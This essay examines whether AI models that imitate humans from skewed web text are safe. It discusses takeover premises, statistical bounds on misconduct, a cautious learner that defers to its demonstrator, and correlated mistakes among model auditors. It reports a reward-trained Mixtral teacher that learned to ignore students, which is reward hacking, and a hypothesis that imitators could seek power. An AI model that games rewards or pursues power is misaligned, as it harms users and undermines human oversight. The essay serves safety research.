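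A low sampling temperature favors the majority's answer, but raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the answers and raised the overall ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had come to assign nearly all the probability to one answer, so sampling rarely produced another. Sending a random 5 percent of the questions to a smaller model without the survey training helped more. It raised Nigeria's ratio from 0.13 to 0.36 on a separate portion of the data, but that was still far from 1.

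Post-training can also make a model worse at following the prompt. Dierking and colleagues tuned models toward one side of six cultural disagreements, such as the individual against the group, and then instructed them to take the other side. The models could do this easily before tuning but became steadily worse at it as tuning went on, even on topics they hadn't trained on. Usually they failed because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side, not because they refused.

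Training the models only to recognize which answer matched which side restored much of the lost ability and mostly didn't change their defaults. This supports the idea that a model can represent more kinds of people than its defaults reflect. But millions of people have written about the views in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the same training would work for people who have written almost nothing.

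For them, more information about the individual seems to help most. Ziaei describes a 2024 project in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model reproduced their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. This method can include someone who never writes, but somebody first has to record that person's words and give them to the model.

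## Whether safety claims need a representative human

Some safety claims hold for any group of humans, however odd, so a developer can support them without the enormous job of interviewing everyone who doesn't write. Other claims can fail if the group is even slightly unusual. The difference is easy to miss because people use "representative" to mean several things.

### What "representative" means

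The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed uses of the term in four papers in 1979 and 1980. They found six, according to Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*:

- praise for the data, with no reason given
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favored some people over others
- a miniature of the population, in which every group has its true share
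- a typical or ideal case
- coverage, meaning that the sample includes every relevant kind of person, in whatever proportions
- a loose term for a sampling method that the writer goes on to describe.

In a village of 90 farmers, nine shopkeepers and one midwife, a ten-person miniature would have nine farmers, one shopkeeper and no midwife. A sample of one person from each occupation would include a midwife, but she would make up a third of it. The typical villager is a farmer. Someone could fairly call the miniature, the sample or the typical villager representative, though they give very different impressions of the village.

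When AI researchers call data representative, they more often mean that it covers the variety in a population than that it is a miniature of the population, with each group in proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine learning conference in 2021, and found the idea of coverage in 61 percent and the idea of a miniature in 14 percent.

Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that a perfect miniature of a population is impossible because it would have to match the population on every trait and every combination of traits. They cite a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to set up a congress of the whole world but can't decide whether one member stands for ranchers, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Anyone who wants a representative corpus therefore has to choose which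 traits matter. For safety, these are the traits associated with dangerous conduct, so a corpus with far too many photographers might still be representative in that respect.

A sample doesn't have to match the population's proportions if the researcher knows how far off it is. Under the sampling theory that Jerzy Neyman helped establish in 1934, some people can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows the chances and weights the results to compensate. Nobody knows these chances for a web crawl. Researchers could use overweight ratios instead, but they can estimate them for only a few traits, such as language.

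The main safety claims about imitators need quite different things from the demonstrators:

| Claim | What the demonstrators must be |
|---|---|
| No human has ever taken total control | Human |
| Very few humans would accept extinction | A miniature with respect to this trait, or people whose weights aren't too far off |
| A good imitator is hard to tell from a human | Varied enough to cover the people and situations that the model will imitate |
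| An imitator will be as decent as an ordinary person | Typical |
| An imitator is about as safe as one trusted person | That person |

The first three are the premises of the argument by Cohen and Hutter.

### "No human has ever"

If no human has ever gained total control over humanity, then no web author has either, so skewed authorship can't make that premise false. The same goes for Cohen and Hutter's claim that no human author can write a takeover plan that works outside a story, because the best planner among web authors can't be better than the best human planner.

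Some of Cohen and Hutter's other replies don't depend on who the demonstrators are, either. For example, they answer the argument that a part of the imitator that decides where to direct attention might seize the world's resources in order to predict better. They reply that this part only needs to understand how its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. A theory of how those choices affect the rest of the planet would be more complicated and wouldn't improve any prediction, so training is unlikely to produce one.

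In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter raises a different problem with the premise. No human has taken total control, the commenter argues, because no human has been able to. To find out how often people would take control, we would divide the number who did by the number who had the chance, but both numbers are zero. The commenter agrees that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because they won't have godlike powers.

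The safety argument seems to depend more on the limit on an imitator's skill than on whether its training text represents humanity. If an imitator is no more capable than a person, it can't take over any more than a person can. If it is much more capable, we can't infer what it would do from the historical record, which covers only people who lacked that power. Adding text from underrepresented groups, such as farmers and grandmothers, wouldn't help, because they have never had that power either.

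Even when people have had the chance to do something, the fact that nobody has done it is limited evidence that nobody will. If each of n people had the same small probability of doing it, that probability could be about 3/n and there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of them did. More than 100 billion people have lived, so for humanity the probability is at most about 3 in 100 billion per lifetime. For a group the size of the 2,107 supersharers of fake news, the limit is about 1 in 700. If no human has ever done something, no member of a small group has either, but this is weaker evidence about what that group will do in the future.

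### "Very few humans would"

The second premise is that very few humans who gained total control would accept human extinction. "Very few" describes a fraction, so whether the premise is true depends on which people we count and how we weight them.

The premise is about people who have gained total control, and they probably wouldn't be a random sample. Suppose that one person in a thousand would accept extinction, and that such people are 50 times as likely as anyone else to try to take control. Among those who try, the fraction who would accept extinction is

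(0.001 × 50) ÷ (0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 4.8 percent

Web text might make this worse, since people who would take risks for status say they talk more about politics online. But the correlation could be negative. A second commenter on the forum argues that people want power largely because they like praise, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them.

The two commenters also disagree about a lesser ambition, taking 10 trillion dollars without broad consent. One thinks very few people would want to do this if they could, and the other would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent would. Both are guessing, and because the disagreement is about people in general, even a perfectly representative corpus wouldn't settle it unless it recorded what people do when they get such a chance.

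### How far skew can raise a rate

We can say more about conduct that people have had the chance to engage in. Divide humanity into groups. Let p(g) be group g's population share, q(g) its text share, and r(g) the rate at which its members do some bad thing when they could. The rate for humanity is

r = Σ p(g) r(g)

If an imitator reproduces each group's conduct in proportion to its text, its rate is

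Σ q(g) r(g) = Σ [q(g) ÷ p(g)] × p(g) r(g)

The term in square brackets is the group's overweight ratio. If no group's ratio exceeds M, replacing every ratio with M can only make the sum larger, so

text rate ≤ M × r

Suppose 0.3 percent of people write 80 percent of the text, the same proportions as for supersharers and links to fake news. Their overweight ratio is 80 ÷ 0.3, or about 267. Conduct with a rate of one in a million among people then has a text rate of at most 267 in a million.

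This is the worst case, and it occurs only if nobody outside the small group ever does the bad thing. The group's own rate would then be 1 ÷ 0.003, or about 333 in a million, and 80 percent of that is 267. If the conduct is more evenly spread, the skew matters much less:

| How common the conduct is among the heavy writers | Text rate per million |
|---|---|
| As common as among everyone else | 1 |
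| Twice as common | 1.8 |
| 10 times as common | 8 |
| 100 times as common | 62 |
| Only they do it | 267 |

On Naver, hateful comments were 2.5 times as common among the most active tenth of commenters as among the least active 40 percent. That ratio would give a text rate of 2.2 in a million here, so a factor of about two seems more realistic than 267 for ordinary nastiness. But fake news sharing was heavily concentrated among a few people, and rare, serious misconduct could be too.

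The bound assumes that the heaviest writers in each group behave no worse than its other members. Treating each person as a separate group guarantees this but makes M larger. Dead authors and chatbots contribute text but have no population share, so they need separate treatment. The bound also doesn't account for reporting bias.

Suppose people use the imitator a billion times a day, and each use offers an opportunity for the bad conduct. At a rate of one in a million, it happens 1,000 times a day, and at 267 in a million, about 267,000 times. A bank or hospital wouldn't accept even the lower number, so when the misconduct is serious, copying humanity in perfect proportion isn't safe enough at this scale.

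A lower sampling temperature would probably help more than a better mix of authors. In a simple choice between good and bad conduct, a temperature of 0.5 roughly squares a small probability, which reduces the 267,000 cases a day to about 71. This works only while the bad option is unlikely. A user who wants help with a theft can write a prompt that a thief would write. The bad option may then be the most probable, in which case lowering the temperature would make the model choose it more often.

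### "Hard to tell from a human"

The third premise, that an advanced imitator will be hard to tell from a human, depends on how much the model has seen of what the people it imitates do. Training data contains little of this for people who write little. A model that learned Gujarati largely from machine-translated text might fool a visitor to Ahmedabad but not someone who grew up there.

When a group of people wrote little of the training text, though, a model tends to draw on what others, such as novelists, have written about them. Novelists presumably don't want human extinction any more than the people they describe do. The gap is therefore a smaller problem for Cohen and Hutter's purposes than it seems, because most of the time the model would still imitate a human, even if the wrong one.

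Situations missing from the text are more worrying. No author has ever been able to run a million copies of himself or read every email in a country, so a model that can do these things has no human examples to follow and must extrapolate from what people do in other situations.

A short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes one way imitating people could go wrong. People make plans, so a good imitator will learn something like their planning process, but imperfectly. A person might plan a few years ahead and stop caring once things are good enough. If the model learned the planning but missed these limits, it might pursue a goal without end and seek power, which helps with most goals. The post acknowledges that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and expresses a lot of uncertainty about how much the problem matters.

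Cohen and Hutter answer a similar argument by arguing that a predictor has to account for all its training data, and nobody in that data takes over the world just to make sure a task gets done. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would do that. A model that predicted ordinary human behavior in most contexts but perfect planning in a few would be needlessly complicated.

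This is a good reply to the extreme version of the worry, but it is less convincing about milder versions because text is a poor record of people's limits. The web has millions of finished novels and company histories, but little from people who gave up after one chapter or decided that their shop was big enough. A model could therefore learn that people are more persistent than they are. This error is much milder than learning that people conquer the world, but a more representative set of authors might still reduce it.

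### A learner that asks when it is unsure

A formal guarantee can hold whether or not the demonstrator is typical. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that is measured against one particular demonstrator, who stays available to answer questions.

The learner starts with many models of how the demonstrator might behave and gives each one a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The learner takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner has the demonstrator act instead.

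Here is an invented example with a bookkeeper as the demonstrator and three models on the shortlist. The numbers are percentages.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 90 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Hold it for a week | 10 | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| Send the money to a friend | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the bookkeeper | – | – | – | 15 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models, so with equal weights it would send the money to a friend about one time in 300. The cautious learner never does so by itself, because two of the models give it no chance of happening. It takes an action only if every model it treats as plausible gives some chance that the bookkeeper would take it.

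Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner began with about half a million possible models of her preferences. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for her help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client requested a restaurant in about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with about 4 percent of requests.

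They prove that the learner asks less and less often over time, and that the correct model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's initial weight. While it stays there, the learner's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Counting the times when the demonstrator steps in, an action is at most twice as likely at any one step as it would be if the demonstrator always acted.

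Small excesses can add up over many steps, and Theorem 5 limits the total. Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. The probability that B happens with the learner in charge, while the correct model is still on the shortlist, is at most

S ÷ [log X − 3 log log(1 + X^(1/3))]³

where X = S/(27p), S = t² × A × (24/w + 12)/α³, and A is the number of possible actions. As p approaches zero, X grows without limit, and the bound approaches zero too. If the demonstrator would almost never cause a disaster, the learner is unlikely to cause one.

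However, the bound shrinks very slowly. With the generous values of two possible actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, S is 9.6 billion, and the bound falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10⁻⁹²³. For an event that the demonstrator causes once in a million times, the bound is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. The correct model also has up to a 10 percent chance of dropping off the shortlist in this example. A smaller α would reduce that risk but make S much larger. So the theorem shows that a very unlikely disaster can stay unlikely, but it doesn't show the same for accidents that happen at realistic rates.

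Training on stored web text doesn't meet the theorem's conditions in any case:

- The learner must be able to ask the demonstrator what to do in its present situation. A file of old web pages can't answer, and many of its authors are dead or anonymous.
- One of the learner's models must match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible for one person, and the web's demonstrator is a mixture of millions of people in different situations.
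- The world has to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. People often treat a message differently once they know that a machine wrote it.
- The designer must set α well below w, which requires a good estimate of w.

Ordinary language models don't use the cautious rule either. They learn something closer to an average of the possibilities, and the exact version of the rule requires far too much computation.

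If someone built such a learner, its demonstrator wouldn't have to resemble humanity. The theorem compares the learner with whoever answers the questions, so a learner that imitates a bookkeeper would copy that bookkeeper's care or embezzlement. If the demonstrator were the web's mixture of authors, the learner would inherit that mixture's risks.

### What happens when developers add rewards

Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain why the usual penalty for moving away from an imitator doesn't reliably keep a reward-trained system safe, even if every demonstrator is trustworthy.

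In situations missing from its training data, a Bayesian imitator must assign some probability to behavior its demonstrators would never choose, especially if that behavior is simple to describe. Reward training can find such behavior and make it much more common while incurring only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. According to the main theorem in "RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", after any simple event that has never happened before, an agent can pursue nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, however safe the demonstrators are. More data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening.

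If developers measured the penalty against a trusted person, it would be infinite for anything that person never does. But if they measure it against an imitator that gives the same action a tiny probability, the penalty is finite, and the agent can take the action despite it.

To look for this in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it for cheerful replies from a student. An empty reply counted as neutral, which was better than a sad one. The teacher learned to say nothing, even to a student who apologized for bothering it, and the student often went silent too. Under the tighter of two limits on how far the teacher could move from the original model, this behavior should have been about as rare as one conversation in 22,000 from the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore students even that often, so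 the original model had probably overestimated how common silence was. Another model compared transcripts and rated the original model's better than this teacher's 85 percent of the time.

The experiment is a clear example of a reward turning a small error in imitation into a habit, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, since Cohen and colleagues didn't show that the best strategies are simple in general. A more representative set of teachers wouldn't have prevented the habit. Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious learner as the starting point instead, though they say no leading language model works this way.

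### Fairness, decency and choice

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much skew matters for safety.

Some would say that unrepresentative training text is a problem of fairness rather than safety. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023) notes that people who work on responsible machine learning generally value representativeness both in itself and as a means to other ends. On the fairness view, a Gujarati speaker deserves a model that understands her, but her absence from the corpus is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The universal premise supports this view, since conduct that no human engages in has a rate of zero however groups are weighted. So does the table of rates, where moderate differences between groups have moderate effects.

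This view seems mostly right for claims about extinction, but it is less plausible for everyday harm. If a model gives a Gujarati speaker the wrong dose of a medicine because it misread her question, the result is both unfair and unsafe.

Others think that skew undermines any claim that an imitator will be safe because ordinary people are decent. The overweight bound helps show which of these claims skew threatens. Suppose that 99 percent of people would return a lost wallet and 1 percent would keep it. If no group's overweight ratio exceeds 2, at least 98 percent of the text-weighted population would return it. If a group's ratio can reach 100, the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows the whole text-weighted population to keep the wallet. A claim based on nearly universal decency can therefore hold despite a lot of skew, but one based on decency with many exceptions may not.

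The phrase "ordinary people" may also describe an ideal. Chasalow and Levy recount the history of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, yet they chose one with a small Black and immigrant population and left its Black residents out of their results. Many readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country. Similarly, someone who says a model will behave like an ordinary person may have a pleasant neighbor in mind, although more of the corpus comes from companies and people who argue about politics.

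This is a strong objection to a careless argument, but it doesn't show that web authors behave worse than other people. They may treat strangers better.

A third group would choose the demonstrators deliberately instead of trying to represent everyone. Surgeons, for example, learn from skilled surgeons rather than from a random sample of people. In their view, if the purpose is good conduct, a developer should look for people who behave well and give them as much weight as possible.

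Chasalow and Levy describe a case that shows when this makes sense. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked readers in every town to pick a man with good judgment to report on the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These volunteers were valuable because they were unlike other farmers. By the 1920s their reports had accuracy problems, partly because neighbors misled them, so the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. It was now using each farm as an example of others, so a farmer's unusual skill became a source of error, and officials eventually turned to random sampling.

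The people whose demonstrations an imitator learns from are also examples, but they show what a developer wants the model to do, whereas the department wanted to know what farms were producing. So the case for selecting demonstrators seems stronger than the case for representing everyone, at least for conduct. A representative sample of humanity would include embezzlers, and few customers would want a model that imitates them.

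Choosing which people to imitate is difficult because somebody has to decide who counts as good, and people from one culture may mistake their own manners for virtue. People may also behave better when they know a developer is watching. And a clean record among a small number of people is weak evidence. If a developer observes 1,000 bookkeepers and none of them steals, the true rate of theft could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would be disastrous for an imitator used a billion times a day. The developer would need other safeguards, such as limits on what the imitator can do without approval.

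Finally, selected demonstrators produce much less text than the whole web contains, so a model that learned only from them would probably be less capable. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk on training methods, Cohen (2026) lists human imitation among several ways to keep AI from seeking control, but warns that they all appear to reduce what a system can do. He suggests that countries will need to coordinate, since developers who accept less capable systems could otherwise fall behind those who don't.

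### When every copy draws on the same authors

Societies rely on people checking one another as well as on each person's good character. A bookkeeper who wants to steal has to get past an auditor, a bank clerk and perhaps a suspicious colleague, who differ from the bookkeeper in what tempts them and what they notice. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who defends Cohen and Hutter argues similarly that many imitators would exist and would limit what any one of them could do. But if the imitators are all copies of one model, they may fail together.

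Suppose that two people must approve every payment, and that each would approve a fraudulent one with a probability of one in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it once in a million times. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

0.001² + ρ × 0.001 × 0.999

With ρ = 0.01, which is almost no correlation, this is 11 in a million. With ρ = 0.5, it is about 500 in a million, so the second approval prevents only about half of the frauds the first one misses.

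Human mistakes are correlated too, since colleagues share habits and training. An imitator with a narrow mixture of authors could make the problem worse. Suppose twelve reviewers check a plan with a flaw that only people from one group would notice. If the group is 10 percent of the population and the reviewers are a random sample, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. If the reviewers are twelve copies of an imitator, each sampling independently from its authors, and the group wrote only 1 percent of the relevant text, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11 percent. At a temperature near zero, every copy gives the majority's answer, so none notices the flaw.

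Coverage matters more than exact proportions here, because one person who objects may be enough. People who write little also have a role in safety because they may notice different things, whether or not they are kinder than anyone else.

There is good evidence that different language models make similar mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. In another 2025 study, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models grading other models' work favor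 those whose mistakes resemble their own, which is a problem if they are used as auditors.

Neither study shows that models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same authors. Some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, and some test questions have faulty answer keys. Most of the models had also been through post-training, often with similar methods. To separate these causes, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text by different groups of authors and measure how often they make the same mistakes. If the models made different mistakes, a developer could train the model that makes payments and the model that checks them on text by different groups.
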